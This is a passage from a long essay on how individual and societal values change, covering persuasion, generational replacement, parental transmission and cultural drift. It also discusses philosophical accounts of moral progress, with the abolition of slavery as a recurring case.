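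The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* replies that autonomy doesn't require people to be the ultimate source of their values, only to be able to assess them critically. The question then becomes whether children's upbringing leaves them able to assess their first values, rather than how they got those values. If two schools teach honesty, but one lets children ask why and the other beats them for asking, only the first leaves them free to revise what they have learned. Callard's university students have more of this freedom, because they can choose a subject whose value they only partly understand and drop it if it disappoints them.

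Christman later changed his test to one of "non-alienation", which Quante (2012) examines in *Autonomous by default*. Roughly, the new test asks whether an adult who reflected on how she acquired a value would now feel alienated from it. This also helps, because we no longer need a four-year-old's opinion. But the adult who answers is a product of the same upbringing. Someone from a closed sect may look back on her childhood with only gratitude, just as the thoroughly conditioned recruit does. Her gratitude counts for more if she has met people who live differently and was free to join them.

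So the objection defeats any test that requires every earlier stage of a person's history to have been legitimate, but not a test that requires more of a process as people become more able to direct it. Much also remains undecided. For example, parents who teach their child to love their religion and parents who teach theirs to question every religion both narrow what the child is likely to become. Cases like these are why Ammann wants to test her account on parenting and education.

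### The button that would make everyone peaceful

If only legitimate changes are acceptable, we will sometimes have to turn down good ones. A commenter on Ammann's account suggested that a change might be acceptable without being legitimate. Some changes may be like a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. If a person and her better-informed self would both endorse crossing it, perhaps it doesn't matter that she can't turn back.

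Ammann saw the appeal of this, since people can be better off for committing themselves to see something through. But she doubted that each person has a single, coherent idealised self, and pointed out that we don't know what such a self would accept. She conceded that her own criterion is modest and will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good from many standpoints. For example, it tells us not to press a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow works through a process that is legitimate for everyone involved. She accepted this limitation because she thought that giving up legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

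Her reply is strongest as advice about who should have such buttons. Anyone who wanted to remake everybody's values would describe the result as peace, and most of them would be mistaken or lying. If they were wrong, nobody would be left who wanted to undo the change. The button might also leave people too peaceful to resist anyone it missed.

The reply is weaker if the button works exactly as the example supposes. War kills people who never agreed to it, and the dead can't determine their own values or correct their course. Someone who cares about self-determination therefore has a reason to press the button as well as a reason not to. If the alternative were a nuclear war that afternoon, many people would press it and think they had wronged everyone in the world. We can judge a change illegitimate and still think it was the lesser evil, just as a doctor may break a promise to save a life.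 Ammann's refusal then has to rest not only on legitimacy but also on how rarely anyone could know that the button works and that nothing else would.

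## How a society's values change

Ammann's test is whether the people going through a change could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. To apply it to a whole society, we need to know how societies' values change. They can change when people argue, raise children, get richer, conquer their neighbours or die. The amount of reflection involved varies from a good deal to almost none.

### Arguments that win people over

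Persuasion leaves the most room for reflection. The researcher Pontus Strimling and his colleagues think they can predict which side of a moral issue it will favour. According to their *moral argument theory*, nearly everyone gives some weight to arguments about harm and fairness, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity mostly persuade conservatives. If people keep hearing both sides, more of them should switch towards the position with the better harm and fairness arguments than away from it.

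A small imbalance is enough. Suppose that each year 2% of a reform's opponents come over to it and 0.5% of its supporters leave. If $p$ is the share who support it, the yearly change is

$$0.02(1-p) - 0.005p,$$

which is positive until support reaches 80%. At 50%, support grows by three quarters of a point a year. If 2% switched in each direction, support would stay at 50%, although more people would be changing their minds.

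In 2019, Strimling and his colleagues tested the theory on 74 issues, using 44 years of American polling. Positions that people connected more strongly with harm and fairness were more likely to gain support, and gained it faster. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says opinion on same-sex marriage moved quickly because its supporters argue mainly from fairness and its opponents from authority and purity. He says opinion on euthanasia moves slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. Nautilus reports that the theory also accounts for the slower gains of abortion rights and affirmative action. In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues added liberty to harm and fairness and designed a preregistered test on 33 issues in 94 societies.

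Trends in polls can't show that arguments caused a change in values, so experiments matter. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. They found support for the idea that harm and fairness arguments can sway anybody, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity sway conservatives. Evidence from ordinary conversation is less direct, because people who like arguing about politics probably differ from other people in many ways. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that the relationship between how often Americans discuss politics and how liberal their moral opinions are differed between liberals and conservatives.

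If the theory is right, many people who changed their minds about marriage did so because of something they already cared about. A conservative who valued both fairness and tradition could approve of the change by her earlier values (prospective endorsement). But the theory predicts opinion from the kind of argument people hear, so a bad argument about fairness might work as well as a good one. Strimling also says people have to be discussing the issue for this to happen, so a government could stop the process by banning the discussion.

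### How often adults change their minds for good

A poll that questions different people each year can't distinguish a convert from a newcomer. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, therefore used panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each panel questioned the same people three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. Kiley and Vaisey compared two models of how someone answers. In the *active updating* model, she starts from her last answer and permanently adds whatever has affected her since. In the *settled dispositions* model, she has a fixed tendency $U$, and events only push her away from it for a while:

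$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \nu_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_t = U + \nu_t.$$

If she is updating, her second answer is the best guide to her third. If she is settled, her first answer is just as good a guide as her second. They therefore estimated the weight $\varphi$ that the second answer deserves:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1].$$

A $\varphi$ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and a higher value indicates that at least some people are updating. The other parameter, $\beta$, measures how predictable people's answers are.

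For example, 2,259 people said in all three rounds whether a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first two rounds, 257 of them changed their answer. If those changes were only noise, about 129 of those people would have repeated their new answer in the third round, and 147 did. So about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

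Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions and found no sign of lasting change on 75 of them. No more than 5% of people changed their views lastingly on any question. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, which they attribute to how prominent the issue was in those years. Support for legal marijuana also rose, but they think that happened mostly because younger people replaced older ones. Similar trends in the polls can therefore come either from many people reconsidering their views or from one generation replacing another.

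*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) is a second analysis of the same questions that treats each question in each panel separately. A model of settled dispositions fitted best in 71% of the 536 cases and a model of active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The evidence favoured updating in every panel for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar, none of which is a value.

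Persuasion could still be important despite these results. Four years is a short time, and if 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move 20 points in forty years. Kiley and Vaisey also note that their method misses any shift that changes everyone's views by the same amount in the same direction, because the constant $\alpha$ absorbs it.

Longer panels show more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, studied 428 measures from six panels in five countries and found that adults continue to change in lasting ways, but that these changes are small compared with the differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put Lersch's average at about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. They argue that researchers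 should measure how much adults change instead of asking whether they do. Across 609 questions from seven surveys, change within individuals made up less than 10% of the systematic variation on average. For questions about abortion, civil liberties and trust in other people, it was close to zero.

Most of the differences between adults' values were in place before they were first surveyed, but some were still forming in early adulthood. For example, when Kiley and Vaisey studied whether people think most others can be trusted, they found lasting change only among those aged 30 or under. Edelmann and colleagues found that Americans without a degree changed more than graduates did on over 80% of the questions they compared. They suggest that college may settle people's views rather than keep them open, although graduates also differ from other people in many other ways.

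When a society's values change because younger generations replace older ones, older people may disapprove of the change until they die, while younger people approve of it without ever having held the old values. Any reflection happens while the young are growing up, and it depends on what they grow up with.

### Growing up in safety

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that generations differ because they grow up under different conditions. People prize what is scarce, and they tend to keep the priorities they form when young. He therefore expected people who grew up with war or hunger to put order and economic security first, and people who grew up safe to care more about self-expression and having a say. He called the first group *materialists* and the second *postmaterialists*. To tell them apart, he asked people to choose the two most important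 of four goals: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech.

In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in the six Western European countries Inglehart studied, and by much more among the old than among the young. To see whether the young became materialists as they aged, he followed each generation through later surveys and found that most kept their priorities. By about 2000, there were roughly as many postmaterialists as materialists.

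Critics questioned whether Inglehart's four goals measured values. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that the list mentioned prices but not jobs. When unemployment replaced inflation as the main worry, people anxious about money had less reason to choose the materialist option, so the survey counted them as less materialist. Some of the trend may therefore reflect economic conditions rather than values.

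The World Values Survey, which Inglehart helped found, has covered a wider range of questions since 1981. In *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021), he reported that 43 of 49 countries became less religious between 2007 and 2019. He thought that societies where many children died needed norms that encouraged large families, and that religions upheld those norms by condemning contraception, divorce and homosexuality. Once most children survived, he thought, people who had grown up in safety no longer saw a need for those norms.

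In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the survey's data from 76 countries and found that their values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, as rich Western countries diverged from much of the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout, but neighbouring countries came to resemble each other more over time. Wealth therefore seems to be only part of the explanation, and countries may not all reach the same values as they get richer.

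New technology, like wealth, can change values indirectly. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found in 2013 that people whose ancestors farmed with the plough, which favoured male strength, still have less equal views about men and women. Farmers adopted the plough without meaning to shape their descendants' views of women. Similarly, parents who work hard so that their children will never go hungry approve of the safety, but many would be dismayed to learn that it might lead the children to lose their faith.

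### What parents pass on

Most parents don't leave their children's values entirely to circumstance. In 2001, the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier modelled what happens when parents want their children to share their traits. Suppose that every adult has trait $a$ or trait $b$ and raises one child, and that a share $q$ of adults has $a$. A parent with $a$ succeeds in passing it on with probability $d_a$. If she fails, the child copies an adult at random, who has $a$ with probability $q$. Her child therefore acquires $a$ with probability $d_a + (1-d_a)q$. A parent with $b$ succeeds with probability $d_b$, so her child acquires $a$ with probability $(1-d_b)q$. In the next generation, the share with $a$ is

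$$q' = q\,[d_a + (1-d_a)q] + (1-q)(1-d_b)\,q.$$

Subtracting $q$ and collecting terms gives $q' - q = q(1-q)(d_a - d_b)$. If we treat time as continuous, this becomes

$$\dot q = q(1-q)(d_a - d_b).$$

The trait whose parents try harder spreads, and it spreads fastest when both traits are common.

How hard parents try depends on what would happen if they didn't. A parent with $a$ needs to worry only about the chance $1-q$ that her child would otherwise copy someone with $b$. If she would mind that by an amount $m_a$, and effort costs her $d_a^2/2$, she chooses $d_a$ to maximise

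$$m_a\,d_a(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2}d_a^2,$$

which gives $d_a = m_a(1-q)$. By the same reasoning, $d_b = m_b\,q$. Suppose, as an illustration, that $m_a = 0.6$ and $m_b = 0.3$:

| Share with $a$ | Effort $d_a$ | Effort $d_b$ | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.03 | +4.6 points |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | +3.8 points |
| 67% | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.27 | −1.9 points |

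The share slowly settles at two thirds, where $0.6(1-q) = 0.3q$, whether it starts at 1% or 99%. Once the share is close to two thirds, the remaining gap shrinks by about a fifth each generation, halving about every three generations.

This explains why minorities persist. When few people share a family's religion, the parents can't rely on the neighbours to teach it, so they set up schools and watch whom their children befriend. Parents in the majority needn't try as hard. If effort didn't depend on numbers, the more determined side would eventually take over completely. If parents instead tried harder when more people agreed with them, with $d_a = 0.6q$ and $d_b = 0.3(1-q)$, there would be a tipping point at one third: trait $a$ would die out if its share started below that and take over if it started above.

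In the example, $a$ ends up twice as common as $b$ because parents with $a$ mind twice as much as parents with $b$ if their children don't share their trait. This result doesn't depend on whether $a$ is a good trait or on what the children would think of it on reflection. Parents approve the traits they pass on for their children, not just for themselves. The model also leaves out adults who change their minds and differences in family size.

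### Customs that outlast their reasons

Bisin and Verdier assume that parents want to pass on their traits and that children copy adults. Nunn (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, uses a model to explain why copying can make sense. Everyone chooses one of two actions. The right one is worth $\beta$ and the wrong one $-\beta$, and which is right depends on the state of the world. In each generation, a shock occurs with probability $\Delta$, after which either action is equally likely to be right. *Non-traditionalists* give up $\kappa$ to find out which action is right, so they always get $\beta - \kappa$. *Traditionalists* copy someone from the previous generation without giving up $\kappa$.

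If everyone else investigates, copying is a bargain, because the person you copy was almost certainly right. If everyone copies, nobody has checked anything for generations. When both types are present, they do equally well if the share of traditionalists is

$$x^* = \frac{\kappa - \Delta\beta}{\kappa(1-\Delta)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.4$, 83% of the society is traditionalist when the chance of a shock is 10%. This falls to 36% when the chance is 30%, because what worked for earlier generations is a poor guide when the world changes often.

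People can copy a useful custom without knowing why it is useful. Cooks in much of Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash. This prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin, but the people who developed the method didn't know that. The Naskapi of eastern Canada burned an animal's shoulder blade and read in the cracks where their ancestors' spirits wanted them to hunt. Nunn says that people are bad at choosing at random unaided, and that this ritual made the choice of hunting grounds effectively random, so the caribou couldn't learn to avoid them. A sceptic who saw no good reason to consult a bone could have persuaded the Naskapi to stop, leaving them with less food.

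But traditions also survive after they stop being useful. Suppose 80% of a society are traditionalists, who copy what others do, and the other 20% reflect on how to act. When the world changes, only 20% of people take up the new action in the first generation. The share rises to 36% in the second generation and doesn't pass half until the fourth.

### Drift, and competition between cultures

Chance would change a society's values even if parents made no effort to pass on their values and neither trait was more useful. In a village of 100 adults split evenly between two traits, random copying typically moves the share with each trait by about five percentage points in a generation. In a country of a million, the shift is about a twentieth of a point. Large countries therefore don't drift far through copying alone, but they can still change by accident when one event affects everyone, such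 as a war that the other side could easily have won.

Competition between groups can eliminate harmful customs that arose by chance. If a village drifts into customs that leave it hungry, its neighbours may absorb it and replace its customs with their own. This can happen without anyone comparing the two ways of life, though the survivors may approve of the result. Robin Hanson, the economist who discussed values with Callard, thinks this process once kept human cultures working well and that we have stopped it from doing so.

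He is mainly concerned with norms that individuals can't easily vary. Anyone can try a new recipe, but someone who favours the sale of organs can't simply start selling them, because nearly every country forbids it. Such norms can compete only if whole cultures adopt different ones. In Hanson's *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultural evolution to driving, where a car stays on the road only if its speed, the bends and the driver's reactions stay within certain limits. For cultures, he thinks four things matter:

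- *Variety.* In 1700, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. States then merged them into a few hundred national cultures, and he believes that the world's elites now share a single one.
- *Selection.* War, famine and disease used to destroy cultures that went wrong. Today cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left.
- *Change in the environment.* Humanity used to double in number about once every thousand years. The world economy now doubles in under twenty.
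- *Change from within.* Peasants tried to live as their parents had, whereas we admire activists who campaign for new norms.

Cultural variety matters because separate cultures are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each culture has a 50% chance of going badly wrong in a given century. If there is only one culture, humanity as a whole faces the same 50% chance. With ten independent cultures, the chance that all of them go badly wrong is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand.

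Hanson told Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that falling birth rates had led him to this view, because several cultural trends were lowering them at once. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every twenty years, might then inherit the world. At that rate, 400,000 people would become 13 billion in three centuries. Hanson admits this is a naive projection but still thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario.

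Readers replied that such groups depend on the societies around them, that they may liberalise as they grow, and that a lot can happen in three hundred years. One pointed out that ideas also compete by spreading from person to person. Slavery became unacceptable even though most of the people who had accepted it had children. People can therefore notice that something is going wrong in their culture and correct it without waiting for a rival culture to replace it.

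Jackson and Medvedev's results also count against Hanson's claim about variety. If the world were settling into one culture, countries' values should have grown more alike since 1981, but they moved apart. Hanson could answer that the survey covers whole populations, while his claim is about elites, who write most of the rules. That may be so, but then he needs stronger evidence about elites than his main evidence, which is that the ones he meets all behave alike.

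### Whether we should want adaptive values

Even if Hanson is right that our values are becoming maladaptive, we can still ask whether we should mind. In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic on LessWrong noticed that Hanson asks people to look at culture from the outside but worries about a less liberal world and the loss of what our civilisation has made. Those worries reflect our own culture's values, and from the outside, the Amish replacing us would be cultural evolution working as it should.

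Hanson replied in the comments that we value things about our culture that other cultures would discard. He wanted people to take the outside view to see the threat. He said that Romans who liked their own culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it. In *Our Big Oops*, he adds that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist.

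This is a good reason to want our values to be adaptive enough to last. It makes adaptiveness a means to other things, so a culture that can already survive has no reason to become more adaptive for its own sake. People could also reasonably accept some risk of dying out to avoid becoming something they despise. Hanson himself says that bringing back poverty, war and disease might restore selection "but at obviously severe costs". Others instead want to shield deliberation about values from competition.

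Hanson counts a change as drift when it has little to do with adaptive pressure, even if activists brought it about. His term therefore also differs from *value drift* in the sense of a change that nobody chose. If a movement persuades a whole country to give up a cruel custom, and everyone reflects carefully and is glad of it afterwards, the country may still have drifted in Hanson's sense. A village that abandons its customs after a famine, on the other hand, may become better adapted without anyone wanting the change.

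### Whether moral change follows advantage

Goetz thought that reflection had little to do with any of this. In *Value evolution*, he claimed that people adopted every moral advance when it profited those in power. On his account, Christianity spread because it let Rome, which could no longer live by plunder, exploit conquered peoples without large armies. He argued that northern Americans turned against slavery because farmers with a short growing season preferred to hire labour when they needed it, and because slavery gave the South extra votes, which it used to pass tariffs that hurt northern industry. He added that farm machines were making slavery unprofitable, and that the South would have given it up by itself if the war had come fifteen years later.

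Commenters found many errors in this history. The Roman Empire reached its greatest extent in about 100 AD and officially tolerated Christianity only in the early fourth century, so it had lasted some two hundred years without expanding. The South bitterly opposed federal tariffs. Machines didn't pick most American cotton until the middle of the twentieth century. Factories run all year, so northern industry could have used slaves whatever the weather. Most of the tropical colonies in the Americas, where crops grow all year, abolished slavery before the United States did. Goetz conceded that his account of Rome was at best an oversimplification.

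The dates they gave are also awkward for him. Pennsylvania passed its abolition law in 1780, and Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, under pressure from Quakers and evangelicals. The historian Eric Williams had argued in 1944 that Britain acted when its West Indian colonies were in decline, which would suit Goetz. But Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that their slave economy was still thriving when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. Parliament later paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending. Some people in power gained from abolition, not least the owners who received the money, but it was an expensive way for Britain as a whole to pursue its advantage. (Whether abolition was also a case of moral learning is a separate question.)

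One commenter offered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a moral change that wasn't profitable for the powerful. Others suggested that corrupt city politicians, corrupt policemen and gangsters had profited from it. Someone pointed out in reply that people who profit from a law may have had nothing to do with passing it. Almost any large change benefits somebody powerful, so we can nearly always find a beneficiary afterwards. Goetz said he hadn't meant "any" literally and the claim only needed to be about 80% true, but nobody in the discussion had counted the cases.

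Nunn's examples suggest a better version of the claim. The Naskapi sincerely believed in their spirits, but the ritual may have lasted because it helped them find caribou. Similarly, abolitionists could have reached their view by honest reflection, while economic conditions determined how far and how fast it spread. Reflection would then produce many moral views, and the advantages they brought would determine which ones spread. This version fits the evidence that security and wealth affect values, and it doesn't assume that anyone was a hypocrite. It is harder to reconcile with the rapid change in opinion on same-sex marriage, from which few powerful people stood to make money. When moral argument and economic interest favor the same change, it is hard to tell from history which one caused it, so cases where they conflict, as they seem to have done in Britain, are the better test.

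## Deciding whether a whole society's change is an improvement

Nearly everyone now thinks Britain's turn against slavery was an improvement, but we judge it by values that the change helped to give us. If Britain had gone on accepting slavery, its people might now remember the abolitionists as cranks. So people might see improvement in their history even if there hadn't been any.

### How drift can look like progress

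In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines describing a culture's values with 26 numbers between −1 and +1. One number might measure how much the culture values racial equality, and another how much it values sexual purity. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these numbers change at random, with no tendency to improve.

Suppose that in each generation every number moves up or down by 0.1 at random. If we ignore the limits at −1 and +1, the expected squared distance between today's values, $V_0$, and those of $k$ generations ago, $V_{-k}$, is

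$$E\,\lVert V_0 - V_{-k}\rVert^2 = 26 \times 0.1^2 \times k = 0.26\,k.$$

This comes to about 1 for four generations ago and about 4 for sixteen, so a society four times as far back is about twice as far from us. Anyone who judges past societies by how much they resemble her own will see a long improvement towards the present, with a few setbacks. Someone living sixteen generations ago would have seen a similar improvement towards his own time, and would see the changes since then as a decline.

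People don't automatically rate their society's present values highest, because they often judge it by ideals that it has lost or never reached. In *Value evolution*, Goetz challenged readers to describe a possible history after which we would believe that people had better values hundreds of years ago. If no history could lead us to that belief, our confidence in progress would not be evidence of what happened. But the admirers of Sparta did believe it, and many people today think that morals are declining.

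Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment, thinks that history contains both improvement and drift. He argues that nearly everyone in history would have agreed that it was better for a slave to be freed if nobody else lost anything by it, because most defenders of slavery claimed either that slaves were better off enslaved or that the benefit to others made slavery worthwhile. When badly treated people come to be treated better, the change is good for them by both the old values and the new. Other changes are not improvements by both sets of values. We see less of our second cousins than our ancestors did, and we leave it to the courts to deal with people who insult us. An ancestor might find us cold and spineless, and it's hard to think of a fact that would prove him wrong.

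A reader objected that some people valued slavery, or the racial order it upheld, for its own sake. In December 1860, William Harris, Mississippi's envoy to Georgia, said that his state would rather see its white people die out than live as equals with black people. Emancipation took away something Harris cared about, and Armstrong's question leaves out such losses. The question therefore shows that people with very different values can agree on who gained from a change, but not that they would agree the gain was worth the loss.

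### What evidence could separate the two

Schwitzgebel contrasts the random walk with an Arc of History Theory, in which values tend to move towards the best ones, slowly and with reversals. If the best score for racial equality is +0.8, a culture near that score should stay near it, and a culture at −0.6 should gradually rise. As an illustration, if each generation closed a tenth of the remaining gap, the expected difference between the two cultures would shrink from 1.4 to about 0.5 in ten generations. Under a random walk, it would not tend to shrink.

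A steady trend within one culture isn't enough to show improvement, because trends can have inertia. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested a random walk with momentum, in which a culture that happens to be moving one way is likely to continue, producing a long, steady trend in whatever direction it first moved. Cultures that had never met would move in different directions, so Schwitzgebel recommends comparing cultures. But few cultures have been isolated in the last five hundred years. If one empire spreads its values to fifty countries, their agreement counts for little more than a single observation.

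The history of slavery gives mixed evidence, and suggests that a value may be hard for a society to adopt but also hard to abandon. The historian Christopher Brown, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed, argues that many civilisations questioned slavery, but that only the British movement of the eighteenth century mounted a lasting and successful moral campaign against it. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such movements to have arisen independently. But countries that abolished slavery have seldom restored it in law, though Napoleon did so in the French colonies in 1802, eight years after the Revolution had ended it.

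Even a clear worldwide trend in values might not be moral progress. Another reader pointed out that large cooperating groups outcompete smaller ones, which would widen people's loyalties whether or not wider loyalties are better. Historical evidence could therefore rule out pure drift without showing that values had improved.

Measures of how well people live avoid some of this difficulty. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) lists falls in extreme poverty, violence, famine and child mortality, which most earlier societies would have welcomed. But a country can become healthier by building drains without caring any more about the poor. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell say that a lucky change for the better is not moral progress in the strong sense, which requires that people became more morally capable or used the moral capacities they already had.

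### What it means for values to get better

Philosophers disagree about what makes one value system better than another. *Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and that a society improves as its values come closer to those truths. *Constructivists* hold that the correct norms are those that a suitable process of reasoning would produce, so a society improves as its values come closer to those norms. *Subjectivists* hold that whether a change is an improvement depends on the values of some person or group.

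The legal scholar Richard Posner concluded from his relativism that "moral progress" had no useful meaning, though he later said only that it is in the eye of the beholder. Others argue in the opposite direction that the abolition of slavery was plainly progress, so any theory that denies this must be false. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, replies that realists and subjectivists can each make sense of moral progress in their own terms. A subjectivist can condemn slavery as firmly as a realist, but she can't say that Harris had overlooked a moral fact.

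Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, takes a position between the two. He had urged people to make ethical choices that would still look good after much moral progress. Some readers asked why they should care about the opinions of future people, who will merely have different views. Karnofsky doesn't think that morality is objective, but he does care what he would think if he had learned and reflected more. He compares this to wanting better taste in art while accepting that taste is subjective. By "progress" he means changes that his reader would count as progress for some good reason, rather than whatever happens next. He therefore doesn't assume that later values are better, which protects him from the illusion that drift creates. But his definition relies on idealised endorsement, with all its difficulties, and he admits that he has nothing to offer someone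 who thinks the acceptance of homosexuality was just a random change.

On any of these views, two changes may be impossible to rank. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses Eve, who has become unprejudiced, and Charlie, who has become very compassionate. Suppose that neither has made more moral progress than the other. If their progress were exactly equal, making Eve slightly less prejudiced would put her ahead of Charlie, but it seems reasonable to deny that it would. The philosopher Ruth Chang says that such things are *on a par*. Whole societies gain and lose in many respects at once, so there may be no definite answer to whether Britain has improved morally since 1800, even if there is one to whether it was right to abolish slavery.

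How people want their values to change matters even if realism is true. People should then want their values to become correct, but they still have to find out what is correct. Buchanan and Powell observe that earlier generations made serious moral errors and that we share many of the biases that misled them. A realist who accepts this has a reason to want a society that can keep correcting itself, which is a preference about how values change.

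A realist also has to choose between different ways of reaching the same values. Buchanan and Powell contrast the American Civil War, which killed around 700,000 combatants, with abolition in the British Empire, which they say involved no bloodshed. They understate the violence in the British case, since the authorities in Jamaica executed more than 300 enslaved people after a rising in 1831–32. Still, a realist can prefer peaceful change to a war that leads to the same values. She may also think that morality leaves some matters open, such as how much a country should value family life compared with solitude. Realism implies that preferences about value change can be mistaken, but it doesn't make them redundant.

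### Judging one step at a time

Buchanan and Powell, drawing on the philosopher Gerald Gaus, object to measuring a society's improvement by how close it is to an ideal society. If the ideal is close to present conditions, it may reflect our blind spots. If it is very different, we can't know whether its parts would fit together, whether it would suit the people who lived in it, or whether we could reach it by acceptable means. We may also do harm if we get only halfway. A vague ideal avoids both problems but gives us little guidance.

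Charles Taylor offered a way to judge a change without an ideal to compare it to. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he described practical reasoning as "a reasoning in transitions". We only have to show that moving from one view to another is a gain, not that the new view is correct absolutely. The move might resolve a contradiction, clear up a confusion, or bring in something important that the old view left out.

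A father who prizes courage mocks his son for crying, then later realises that he had confused being brave with hiding fear. He still cares about courage, but he understands it better, and to go back he would have to forget a distinction he has learned. The man who grew up to care mostly about his garden is also glad of his change, so it has retrospective endorsement, but he could tell an equally good story about a gardener who discovered ambition. Taylor's test therefore requires more than satisfaction with the result. The story of the correction must also be true, because Elsa's cult could teach her to say, sincerely but falsely, that she used to confuse music with noise.

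Bernard Williams doubted that we can show the largest changes in a society's outlook to be improvements by standards that people on both sides could recognise. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), he called a history that shows this *vindicatory*. The history of science often qualifies, because a new theory may explain what supporters of rival theories were already trying to explain. Liberals didn't defeat the defenders of the old monarchies in this way. To win the argument, they would have needed an aim that both sides shared and that liberal ideas served better, and Williams saw little reason to think there was one until late in the process. He thought liberals could still keep their values while accepting that these might never have arisen, because a history that fails to vindicate an outlook doesn't refute it.

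Some converts did share an aim with the people who persuaded them. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder who edited a pro-slavery paper in South Carolina. In 1835 he read a textbook's argument that slavery violated people's right to liberty, and found he couldn't refute it without giving up his own republican principles. He eventually freed the people he held and became an abolitionist. Unlike a history of Harris's defeat, which came through war, a history of Brisbane's change is vindicatory in Williams's sense, because he was persuaded by a principle he already held.

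Philip Kitcher also thinks we should look at what a society is moving away from. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes morality as a technology people developed to deal with the conflicts that arise when they fail to respond to each other's wishes. We judge progress in medicine by whether doctors can cure diseases they couldn't cure before, not by how close medicine is to perfection. Kitcher thinks societies likewise make moral progress by solving moral problems.

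But people also disagree about what the problems are. In 1851, the Louisiana doctor Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, and he recommended ways to prevent it. He thought he was solving a problem. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher says that a complaint identifies a real problem if it would survive a discussion that included everyone affected, relied on accurate information, and in which people tried to understand each other. Cartwright's complaint would not have survived a discussion that included the people who had run away. Such a discussion is another idealisation, though a more modest one than imagining people who know everything.

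In *Moral change*, Heng (2024) objects that accounts of moral progress as problem-solving neglect conflicts between values. Living by one value often means sacrificing another, so a solution can create a new predicament. A country that frees its young people from their families' control may leave its old people lonely. Kitcher could count the loneliness as the next problem, but if solving it restored the families' control, the country would be back in its original situation despite having solved a problem at every step.

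Buchanan and Powell judge progress by more than one standard. They count better compliance with valid moral norms, but also improvements that they don't think reduce to it, such as better motives. They regard their list as provisional, because later generations may find that some items don't belong on it or think of new ones. They also allow that the concept of progress might become stricter. If societies increasingly found ways to improve without violence, people might eventually refuse to call a violent change progress.

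Buchanan and Powell answer the possible objection that a list anybody can revise isn't much of a standard by asking how reliable the judges are. We should trust a verdict more if people reached it with good information, in discussions that didn't exclude opposing views, and with some protection against predictable biases. Inequality is one source of bias. Buchanan and Powell illustrate this with Tocqueville's story of a French aristocrat, a caring grandmother, who wrote approvingly to her daughter that the authorities had tortured a tax protester to death and hanged thirteen others. Inequality can also produce false evidence. If a society keeps women out of schools, they will have few chances to show what they can do, and men will take this as proof that women can't learn.

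People can best judge whether equality is an improvement once they have some of it. A defender of hierarchy may object that this biases the judgment toward equality, and he would be right if the only evidence were that people in equal societies like equality. But he also predicts that women can't learn, and a society can test that by letting them attend school.

### What the British learned about slavery

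John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. Anderson opens a lecture on abolition with Newton's case, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

Most people now believe that the millions who changed their minds about slavery were learning something. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know this without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. She proposes judging the method by which people changed their norms, an answer she summarises in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023). If the method tends to reveal mistakes, we have some reason to think the new norms are better. She discusses two such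 methods, reducing bias and conducting *experiments in living*, in which people try out new arrangements and see how they work.

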